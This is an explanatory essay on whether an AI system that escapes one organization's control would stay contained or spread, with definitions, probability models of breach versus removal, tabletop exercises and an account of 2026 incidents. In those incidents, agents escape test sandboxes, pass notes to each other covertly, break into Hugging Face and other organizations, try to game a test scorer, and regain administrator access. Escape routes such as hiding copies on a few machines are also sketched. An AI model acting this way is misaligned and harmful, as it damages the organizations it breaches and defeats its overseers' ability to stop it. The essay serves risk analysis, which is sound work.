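# Whether a localized loss of control over AI stays local

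## What a localized loss of control is, and what would make it stable

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when an AI system acts outside anyone's direction and people cannot easily stop it. Researchers and governments mostly discuss it as a danger to all of humanity, but it could also happen on a smaller scale. In a localized loss of control, an AI system escapes the control of one firm, industry or country while people elsewhere continue to direct their own AI systems. The question is whether this situation can last or will soon end, either because people remove the system or because control fails everywhere.

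An AI system needs weights, scaffolding and compute to keep working outside the organization that built it. The *weights* are the file of learned numbers that makes up an AI model, and running the model on another machine requires copying that file there. *Scaffolding* is the software around a model that gives it tools, a memory and repeated turns, so that it can act as an agent instead of answering one question at a time. *Compute* means the processors that train or run AI models, and the time on them.

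### Definitions of loss of control

Discussions of loss of control usually start from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks for policymakers. It uses the term for cases where nobody controls at least one general-purpose AI system and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". A model that a thief steals and runs for his own ends does not meet this definition, because the thief controls it. A loss of control can be localized because the definition concerns only the systems that have escaped, and every other AI system may still follow its operators' instructions.

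The 2025 edition, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), referred instead to AI systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". That left it unclear whether a case would count if recovery was possible but extremely costly. Under the 2026 wording, it does. This matters for localized cases, since people may well be able to remove a system that controls one firm or one country if they accept the cost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its response scheme on the same distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery. It says governments need plans for containing and then eliminating the system in the first case, but that only work done beforehand is useful in the second, because no response plan would help.

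Other definitions are wider. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, focuses on the individual operator. In its *Q&A* (2026), control is lost once a model has strayed so far from its authorized limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the results. By that definition, a firm could lose control of a model that its government could still shut down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes the broadest view, treating partial losses of control as an everyday fact of social life and setting the goal of building institutions that can absorb them, reset and rebuild.

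The narrow definition of 2026 is the right one for asking whether a loss of control lasts, because a fault that an engineer fixes in an afternoon has no long-run behaviour worth studying.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates active from passive loss of control. Passive loss of control happens when people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making the important decisions themselves. An escaped system is a case of active loss of control, which requires an AI system that can undermine control, is inclined to do so, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 the report found early signs of these capabilities in existing systems, at levels too low for a loss of control. That judgement predates the summer of 2026, when AI models carried out hacks on the open internet that their developers had not intended, as Transformer's *What the latest rogue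 AI incidents should teach us* described.

### Degrees of severity and persistence

A single definition of loss of control covers both a bad week for one company and human extinction without distinguishing them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried to address this in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

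They place scenarios along two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping the harmful process it has already started. One can be harder than the other. If an AI system released an engineered virus, people might switch off the system within a day but fight the epidemic for years.

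From the axes the researchers derive three degrees:

- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult and possibly very expensive, but it can be done.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and as permanent as an event can be, for example human extinction.

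The line between deviation and bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion of damage. A 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation to get their threshold. On their logarithmic scale, one dollar of damage scores 0, $550 trillion scores 100, and the threshold scores 62. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios causes about $30 billion of damage, so none of them is a deviation, and four end in human extinction.

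Stix and colleagues say plainly that the boundaries are inexact. A more important limitation here is that they lacked separate data for the two axes and used the same economic estimate for both, so persistence rises in step with severity and every scenario lands on the diagonal. A localized loss of control that lasted would probably sit well off that diagonal, because it would do modest damage but its cause would be very hard to remove. Such a case could be plotted on these axes, but the 12 data points do not show whether it is likely.

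A loss of control is "bounded" if people can contain it, whether or not it is "localized". A worldwide blackout that engineers eventually reverse would be bounded but not localized, while a system that nobody could ever remove from a single country would be localized but not bounded.

### Breakout, full escape and rogue deployment

News reports often use "escape" for events that differ in who can switch the system off, which decides how they end. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Its running example is the attack by a swarm of AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Sourbut, AI systems have already broken in and broken out, while full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical, though perhaps near.

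A *breakout* occurs when an AI agent acts outside the environment its developer confined it to, while the model still runs on the developer's own computers. In a *full escape*, the model runs on computers that its developer cannot switch off. A developer that notices a breakout can stop the agent by shutting down its own machines. After a full escape, somebody has to find the computers and then persuade or compel their owners to stop the model. Most breakouts would fall short of the 2026 definition of loss of control, however much damage they did, because the developer could easily regain control.

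The related term *rogue deployment* comes from Redwood Research's 2024 essay *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*. It means a running copy of a model without the safety measures that its developer applies to every authorized copy, such as having a weaker, trusted model review everything the stronger one does. A rogue deployment is *internal* if the copy runs inside the developer's data centre and *external* if it runs on outside hardware. An AI system, a dishonest employee or a foreign spy can start one, though in the last two cases a person may still be in charge of the model.

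| | Where the model runs | Safeguards | Can the developer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Developer's computers | May still be working | Yes, once it notices |
| Rogue internal deployment | Developer's data centre | Absent | Yes, at worst by closing the whole site |
| Full escape | Other people's computers | Absent | No |

Redwood Research argues that internal rogue deployments are harder to prevent than external ones but easier to end. Model weights are very large files, so a limit on how much data may leave the building could catch an attempt to copy them out, but no such bottleneck exists inside. An agent that does AI development on a machine holding its own weights might need only about twenty lines of simple code to start an unmonitored copy of itself. However, the developer knows where the data centre is and can shut all of it down, or destroy it if necessary. The argument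 is based on how such systems are built, and the essay reports no experiment.

The compute behind a rogue deployment can vary enormously. At the small end, Redwood Research imagines an agent that diverts a training job with an allowance of 100 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of processor most AI models run on). At the large end, a system has compromised a data centre so thoroughly that it uses most of the machines without anyone noticing. A small, brief deployment can still lead to a long one, because even ten GPUs for one hour might allow thousands of consecutive actions, which the system could use to look for a more permanent place to run.

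### Three senses of "localized"

People who call a loss of control local may mean where the system runs, what it controls, or whom it harms. Two invented cases show that a loss of control can be local in one of these senses and far from local in another.

Suppose an AI system sets up a rogue internal deployment at a software company. It runs in one data centre and controls only the servers that build new versions of the company's product. Every week the company sends an update to customers in ninety countries, and the system can plant a flaw in each update. The harm is global, even though the system's location and control are local. The remedy is also local, because one owner can turn off the data centre.

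Control and harm can be local even when the AI system runs all over the world. For example, copies of a system could run on rented and hijacked servers in thirty countries, all working to keep control of one small nation's payment network. That nation's residents would suffer almost all of the damage, and its government would have the strongest reason to remove the system but authority over hardly any of the machines. Gruetzemacher likewise notes that an incident may occur in a single country while the system entrenches itself globally, so that a response requires either cooperation between governments or violations of other nations' sovereignty.

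Anyone who claims that a loss of control "stayed local" should specify whether they mean where the system runs, what it controls, or whom it harms. Where the system runs largely determines who can remove it. What it controls affects how easily it can obtain money, machines and further access, and so whether it can grow. Whom it harms affects who will act against it, and a country may be slow to help remove a system that runs there but harms nobody there.

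An AI system may also need much less to survive in one place than to operate everywhere. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced system would depend on: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. He argues that a system would need all five to function globally but only some of them to survive locally or regionally. This is a premise of his framework, which he does not test. If it is right, a system far too weak to take over the world could still be very hard to remove from one region.

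### Stable, metastable and transient

A *stable* outcome persists because disturbances to it die out. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable because it rolls back when pushed. A *transient* stage turns into something else without being disturbed, as when a marble on the side of the bowl rolls down. A *metastable* state is between the two, surviving small disturbances but ending when a large enough one arrives. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid below its freezing point for a long time, until a knock or a speck of dust makes it freeze.

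Some disturbances shrink an escaped AI system's presence, such as a security update, a police raid on a data centre or an unpaid hosting bill. Others enlarge it, such as a newly discovered software flaw that exposes thousands of machines at once. A localized loss of control is stable if the system recovers to roughly its former size after losing half its copies, and if something pushes it back after a lucky expansion. A system that recovers from every loss and keeps every gain is on its way to spreading generally, even if it occupies a single firm today.

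Three ends are possible:

1. *Removal*: no running copy is left, and no dormant copy that could start again.
2. *Lasting but bounded presence*: the system goes on existing outside human control, within limits of place or power, while people keep control of AI elsewhere.
3. *General spread*: the loss of control extends to most of the firms, sectors or countries that had so far escaped it.

Removal is a demanding standard. Gruetzemacher accepts that a system may survive in a contained state during the first phase of a response, but he warns that it might leave dormant clones on scattered devices. Lifting the containment measures before eliminating the threat, he adds, would return everyone to the original situation. A system that stays small only because governments keep networks disconnected is metastable at best, since its confinement lasts only as long as they keep up the effort.

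Whether a situation counts as lasting depends on the period in question. If an AI system occupied a country's servers for eighteen months before the authorities removed it, its presence would be lasting over a one-year period but transient over a ten-year one.

The longer the period considered, the less of the world can be assumed to stay constant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. METR, which measures this, has reported a faster pace since 2024. Even at the slower rate, that length would more than triple in one year and grow nearly four hundredfold in five. A balance between an escaped system and the people trying to remove it might hold easily for a month, because neither side would change much. Over five years, it would have to survive several generations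 of new AI models on the defenders' side, and possibly on the escaped system's.

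## The argument that an AI able to escape one organization could escape everywhere

The usual reason to doubt that a loss of control can stay local is that an escape reveals ability. An AI system that has defeated the controls at one organization may well be able to defeat them at the next. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Beating one organization's controls takes skills that also work against other organizations.
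2. Networks connect the organizations, so a system that has escaped one of them can reach the others.
3. Copies of the system are cheap to make and to run.
4. The system has a reason to spread.
5. Defenders do not improve faster than the system does.

If all five premises are true, a localized loss of control does not stay local, because the system breaches one organization after another until it has reached them all. But people who accept this conclusion have very different AI systems in mind, and the premises are far easier to defend for some systems than for others.

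### Decisive strategic advantage

The oldest version of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. He argues that whether anyone gains such a lead depends largely on how quickly AI becomes superintelligent. An AI system that went from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or weeks would probably get there before any rival had begun, and nobody would have anything comparable to use against it. If the change took decades, several projects could well go through it at the same time.

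Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a sufficiently capable system with even a modest connection to the outside world could easily become powerful enough to do without human infrastructure. If so, it would hardly matter how many organizations had good defences.

Most of the five premises are easy to grant for a superintelligence. By definition it would be better at computer security than any human expert, so it would not depend on one firm's mistakes, and it would probably find money and computers more easily than any human criminal. Whether one system will ever be so far ahead of all the others is still open to dispute. The conclusion also doesn't carry over to weaker systems. An AI agent can get out of one company's test environment long before it could overcome the rest of the world's defenses, and for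 such an agent each premise needs its own evidence.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave a much more immediate version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He was responding to the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI agents during a test. He argued that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment (the pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet 6 to 12 months later and hold it through "a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

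Amodei forecasts what a swarm could do, with a window of March to September 2027, but gives no probability that one will do it. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars scores about 75 to 81 out of 100 on the scale of Stix and colleagues, well above the threshold for a bounded loss of control. Such a botnet would therefore be general in its reach but still leave people able to recover. World domination by a superintelligence, by contrast, would be an existential risk as defined in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), meaning that humanity could never regain its full potential.

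Security specialists soon objected. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Greg Notch of the security firm Expel, who called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such plots are easy to invent if nobody has to show how they would happen. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security firm, considered a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible and very expensive, and thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. The definition matters because a swarm might have a foothold in every country while directing only a small fraction of the world's computers. That is much easier to imagine within a year than control of nearly every connected machine, and Amodei gave few specifics about which he meant.

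Commercial interests are little help in deciding whom to believe. Critics had dismissed earlier warnings about AI as hype, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). But security firms usually gain from fear of hackers, so their scepticism is somewhat more credible.

### Whether the skills carry over

An AI system may escape its developer using means it has nowhere else. An agent that helps to build AI models might hold login credentials, read the code of the software that monitors it, and start jobs on the machines that store its weights. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, treats such circumstances separately from capability. It distinguishes a system's deployment context, its *affordances* (its resources and opportunities for affecting the world) and its *permissions* (what it is authorized to do with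 them). A system that escaped by abusing its permissions would have none at the next company, so its escape would not show that it could also defeat that company's security.

The Hugging Face attack is evidence on both sides. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the agents escaped OpenAI's test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the infrastructure meant to isolate them. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they had no insider position, so at least some of their skill carried over. But the test environment was easier to escape than a working system ought to be. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the agents' full hacking ability. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, described the security of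 the test environments as extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of an OpenAI advisory council, attributed the hack to negligence.

If many organizations run similar AI systems behind defences of varying quality, the first escape will tend to come from one of the most weakly defended. Because of this selection effect, the escape is little evidence of how well the strongest defences would hold, and anyone who treats it as typical will overestimate how easily an AI could escape the other organizations.

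The best argument that an AI able to escape one organization could escape others is that they share software. If thousands of companies use the same product, a system that finds one flaw in it can breach all of them without learning anything new about each. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. As a small-scale precedent, researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat and pass to the victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Because people directed that work, it is evidence about the flaw and the tools but not about whether an AI system would do the same unprompted.

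The premise is therefore sound for organizations that share software with the first victim or have weaker defences, but doubtful for a well-defended organization that built its systems differently.

### Reaching other computers and running on them

Dhamani's main objection to Amodei's forecast was that the internet consists of disparate networks and technologies, so no single method of attack would work on all of them. The opposite view is based on events like the faulty update that a cybersecurity firm sent out in 2024, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, according to Gulf News. An AI system in control of such an update channel would have the same reach. Yet the fault directly affected only machines that ran the firm's software, and others were affected because they depended on those machines. An AI system can spread very quickly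 among the customers of one supplier, but it then has to start again to reach the customers of another.

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out that an AI system on one computer could copy itself to any others it can access. The difficulty is in gaining that access and finding hardware good enough to run the model. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, told Gulf News that a system might approach a cloud provider and either pay for computing or use a customer's account without the customer noticing. It would then have fully escaped, and could hack more hardware or acquire Bitcoin.

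John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers this unrealistic for now, because today's most capable models need massive data centres and few places in the world could host them. That seems too strong for a single copy, since developers need whole data centres largely to serve millions of users at once. Still, a swarm of the size that attacked Hugging Face would need far more hardware than a single copy. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, contrasts AI swarms with older botnets, whose owners hijack cheap devices and pay almost nothing to keep them. An AI swarm needs models and compute for as long as it runs. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can watch it and cut it off. No provider has that control over an openly available model, but the computing still costs money.

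These objections apply more to where the system runs than to what it controls, since a hijacked office computer can take commands from an AI model without hosting it. A swarm on a few hundred powerful servers could direct millions of ordinary machines running simple malware, which is probably the most plausible form of the botnet in Amodei's forecast. Such a botnet would have a weakness that older ones lack, because anyone who found and switched off those servers would remove the AI directing it, though the malware itself might go on doing damage.

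### Reasons to spread, and defenders who learn

Bengio gives the standard argument that an AI system would try to expand. Whatever goal a system has, understanding and controlling its surroundings makes success more likely, so control becomes a subgoal even if nobody asked for it. In his example, a system takes over more and more machines to gain computing power for the task people gave it.

The argument is strongest for a system with open-ended goals, because more resources would always help it pursue them. It is weaker for an agent with a goal it can finish. The agents in the Hugging Face attack put much of their effort into manipulating the scoring of their test. An agent seeking a high score has a reason to break into whatever computer holds the answers or the grading software, but no obvious reason to go on to break into a bank. Aguirre, who takes the danger seriously, concedes that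 an AI system might have no clear motive to hack into a hospital, although people who used one for ransom or in a geopolitical conflict would. A system with a reason to spread may also have a reason to wait, because expansion attracts attention.

A company like Google can strengthen its systems against new attacks fairly quickly, but Gulf News reports that schools, hospitals, water works and small firms may need years to patch their software. There are enough of these weaker targets to sustain an escaped system even if it never breached a well-defended one. Defenders can also use AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built ones.

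Other organizations can also learn from a first escape. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei published an essay urging every leading AI company to act as if it had happened to them. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Organizations can patch the flaw that the escaped system used, change their passwords and watch for its methods. This is a serious problem for the argument, because a system that escaped one organization may face stronger defences at the next.

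The warning helps only if somebody notices the escape, understands it and tells the others. OpenAI's agents had already targeted RubyGems, a public store of software packages, in May 2026, but according to Franzen, Reuters reported this only in September. People may also misread what they see. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research institute, in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. In a real escape, this disagreement would have given the system time to act.

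### Similar models escaping independently

Control could also fail at many organizations without anything spreading between them. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause disables several components meant to back each other up, as when a flood reaches all the emergency generators in a basement. AI developers train similar models on similar data with similar methods. If those methods tend to produce models that evade their controls, models may escape at several firms in the same year.

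This version needs only part of the original argument. It depends on how much the firms' models and controls have in common. Because every firm supplies its own model and computers, it doesn't matter whether networks connect the firms or whether copies are easy to make. The remedies also change, because disconnecting one firm's network does nothing for the others, while repairing the shared training method would help them all. The first failure also gives every other firm direct information about its own model.

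Amodei's essay contains some evidence for a common cause. He writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and warns against treating the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure. However, the Anthropic cases he cites also arose in cybersecurity evaluations, where developers deliberately have agents hack. The shared cause may therefore be how companies run such tests, which they can change within weeks, rather than how they train models. The incidents so far don't show which explanation is correct.

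Companies that rent their AI from the same developer are even more closely linked. If a thousand businesses use agents built on one model, the agents all share the same weights and probably the same faults, so they could misbehave at all thousand businesses on the same day. But as long as the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can stop all the agents at once. Independent escapes at several developers are harder to end, because each developer would have to deal with its own, and a government could face several escaped systems with different abilities and aims.

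### How correlation changes the odds

The chance of an escape everywhere depends heavily on whether organizations fail together. Suppose six organizations each run an AI system that has a 50% chance of escaping. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all six systems escape is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The chance that none escapes is the same, so the chance that at least one escapes is about 98%. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, either all six systems escape or none does, so the chance of an escape somewhere and the chance of an escape everywhere are both 50%.

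In an intermediate case, one shared toss determines all six outcomes half the time, and each organization has its own toss the other half.

| How the six outcomes are linked | Escape somewhere | Escape everywhere | Escape at some but not all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 98.4% | 1.6% | 96.9% |
| Shared half the time | 74.2% | 25.8% | 48.4% |
| Perfectly correlated | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The average number of escapes is three in every row, but as correlation rises, the escapes cluster more and a localized outcome goes from almost certain to impossible. People who agree on how secure each organization is can therefore still disagree completely about whether a loss of control would stay local.

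Unequal defences can also make an escape somewhere far more likely than an escape everywhere. If the weakest of the six organizations has a 90% chance of an escape, each of the others has a 10% chance, and the outcomes are independent, then an escape somewhere is still 94% likely, while an escape everywhere has a chance of less than one in 100,000. Frequent escapes would then provide almost no evidence about the danger of a general loss of control.

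### Repeated attempts

The 1.6% chance of breaching all six organizations assumes that the system gets only one attempt at each. If it had five independent attempts at each organization, each with a 50% chance of success, it would have a 97% chance of breaching any given organization and an 83% chance of breaching all six. Repeated attempts can undo most of the protection that independence gives, provided that nobody removes the system first.

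The outcome is then a race between the next breach and removal. Let the system breach new organizations at an average rate *b* per month, and let defenders remove it completely at an average rate *r*, with both events happening at random and both rates constant. The probability density of the next breach coming at time *t* is *b*e^(−*bt*), and the chance that the system has survived until then is e^(−*rt*). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times gives

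P(next breach comes before removal) = *b*/(*b* + *r*).

If breaches come once every two months and removal takes one month, on average, the chance that the system breaches another organization before it is removed is 0.5/1.5, or one in three. To get from the first organization to all six, it has to do this five times in a row, which happens about once in 243 cases. Even if breach and removal are equally fast, it reaches all six only 3% of the time. To have an even chance, it needs to breach organizations nearly seven times as fast as defenders can remove it.

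Constant rates don't account for the warning that a first escape gives the remaining organizations. If they respond by halving the breach rate and doubling the removal rate, a system that started with equal rates has a one in five chance of breaching each later organization before being removed. Its chance of doing so five times in a row drops from 3% to 0.03%.

Each breach may also make the next one easier by giving the system more computers, passwords and money. Suppose the two rates start out equal and the breach rate doubles after every success. The system's chances of winning the five races are then 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and 16/17, and it wins them all 22% of the time. Adding more organizations barely helps the defenders, since the system's chance of winning every race never falls below about 21%. Almost all of its risk of losing is in the first two or three races, so acting quickly at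 the start helps the defenders far more than becoming stronger later.

The model assumes that removal is a single event that eliminates every foothold at once. A system with separate footholds might lose one and keep the rest, and modeling that case requires the reproduction number used in epidemiology.

### A tabletop exercise in which the shutdown failed

There is little real-world evidence about the last steps of the argument, so people have tried them in exercises. One exercise in Washington, D.C., whose players included AI researchers and current and former officials, followed *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems that improve AI lead to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. According to one participant, the AI system in the game went rogue in a way nobody could miss. The players agreed to shut AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers, but they still lost. The shutdown took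 a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every other AI system that might have competed with it.

The exercise illustrates why defenders need to remove the system quickly, before it breaches somewhere new. If removal takes three months on average and the system finds a new hiding place once a month, it will find another one before its removal three times out of four. The players also discovered that a complete shutdown takes away the defenders' own tools, a trade-off that is easy to miss on paper. An exercise is a good way to find such problems because people run into the consequences of their own plans.

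The Washington game cannot show how likely the outcome is. It never tested whether the system would want to survive, because such exercises assign that desire. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes another simulation of *AI 2027* in which a participant was given the role of the rogue AI. The Washington players also did not play out the final defeat in detail. They largely agreed, in discussion at the end, that a hidden superintelligence would probably find some way to expand its power. Participants at RAND were similarly pessimistic. They thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, citing how far the attack had already spread in the scenario they received.

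Which side wins depends on the assumptions. In one exercise by AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It negotiated an international pause, and the human side won easily. In another, China was the unusually competent and worried government, but it had too little leverage to bring about a pause, and the AI systems won just as easily.

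The Washington result depends most heavily on the assumption that a superintelligence could keep running on a few computers after the world had unplugged its servers. The players would have won if Thickstun is right about the hardware that capable models need. But if a much smaller model could do the same work, even a faster shutdown might have come too late.

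## How far escaped agents got in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organizations without anyone asking them to, mostly during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are better evidence than any exercise of whether skills that work against one organization also work against others, how many organizations a single incident reaches, and how quickly defenders respond.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

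The attack on Hugging Face began in a test called ExploitGym, whose 898 tasks each require an agent to exploit a specific software flaw. In July, OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and on a research model it never intended to release. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a closed environment without internet access, but could fetch software packages from a shared internal store. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

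OpenAI had not intended the agents to communicate, but the agents discovered that they could leave notes for each other in the package store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July.

The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the store's software. On 10 July one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The next day about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face's own systems. They ran commands on 41 production workers (the server programs that process its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running commands there, they had administrator-level access to several server clusters.

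The agents got much less access to other organizations than to Hugging Face, and used them as tools for the attack on it. They stored files in one user's account on a platform that OpenAI does not name, and they took over one customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, to relay their traffic. Modal confirmed that its own platform had stayed secure. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

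OpenAI has since searched more of its models' past activity. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organizations that its models might have bypassed their security controls, impaired their services or otherwise affected their websites, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026). Some of these cases were less serious than break-ins, such as agents turning public wiki pages into message boards, but agents evidently reached outside systems much more often than the best-known cases suggest.

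METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply when the break-in revealed little about the scorer and many of the agents' runs ended. This fits the view that an agent with a limited goal spreads only as far as the goal seems to require, though in this case the agents spread to another company's servers.

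### How the attack ended

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. Before that announcement, Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without learning whose model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

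Luck may also have helped limit how far the agents got. METR found that a large share of them, including every central attack coordinator it had identified, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators do not know why.

OpenAI was slower. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Its monitoring raised an alarm about the agents on 19 July. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, 12 days after the agents first reached the internet.

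Hugging Face had removed the agents from its systems, but OpenAI was still running its tests. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and may have exposed part of it to internet traffic. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this a "significant loss of control" at a conference in November. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes him as saying that the agents that broke into Hugging Face "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well".

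OpenAI gives a different account, in which some of the agents involved on 19 July ran on another internal model and regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in the package store. For anyone trying to remove an escaped system, this is arguably worse than a return of the same agents, because stopping every agent is not enough if later ones can use what earlier ones left behind.

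An earlier clean-up had also failed. Agents had taken over the package store in late June. An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's responders to the test, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. After the agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Blocking those flaws gave little protection, because agents found another one and were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that OpenAI failed to act on.

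Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it had strong advantages in responding because it owned the machines and knew the models. It stopped the test on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything running on that family of models, but on 29 July it found one more version and shut that down too. The complete shutdown took nine days on OpenAI's own computers, so searching other people's computers would probably take much longer.

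The evidence for these last events is weaker than for the attack. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period up to 13 July, so nobody independent has confirmed its account of the takeover on 19 July or of its own response.

### One testing firm and three developers

OpenAI's announcement led other companies to check their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained access to a real organization's production systems. All three involved test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation firm.

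A misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access on, and Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. One real company became a target because it shared its name with the fictional company in the test.

Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a business's user data and deleted records, according to Hindustan Times, and an internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before stopping. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that 15 systems ran the package. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information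 after trying and failing to abort.

Anthropic learned of the first three incidents only afterwards, so it did not stop them. The earliest dated from April (McKerchar, 2026, *When AI doesn't know the target is real*), which means Anthropic did not notice it for about three months.

Google and Meta had similar incidents, also in tests with Irregular. In May a Gemini model got online through a configuration error and entered the systems of three companies, using public information and guessed credentials. A Meta model, which the news site The Information identified as Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a flaw in a third-party service and changed a company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach in August after The Information reported it, and said the model had not escaped a sandbox.

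Together, these tests led to break-ins at seven organizations, assuming none was broken into twice. They are a clear example of common-cause failure, because Anthropic, Google and Meta had all used the same testing firm, and in each case the internet connection was on by mistake. Nothing spread from Anthropic to the other two.

Insecure sandboxes are easy to fix, but OpenAI's investigation suggests another cause that is harder to fix. During one of the training runs behind its research model, the model began to probe computer systems it was not supposed to touch more often, because some of these attempts had earned it a reward. If other developers' training has the same effect, their models may share the tendency even after every sandbox is secure.

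### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

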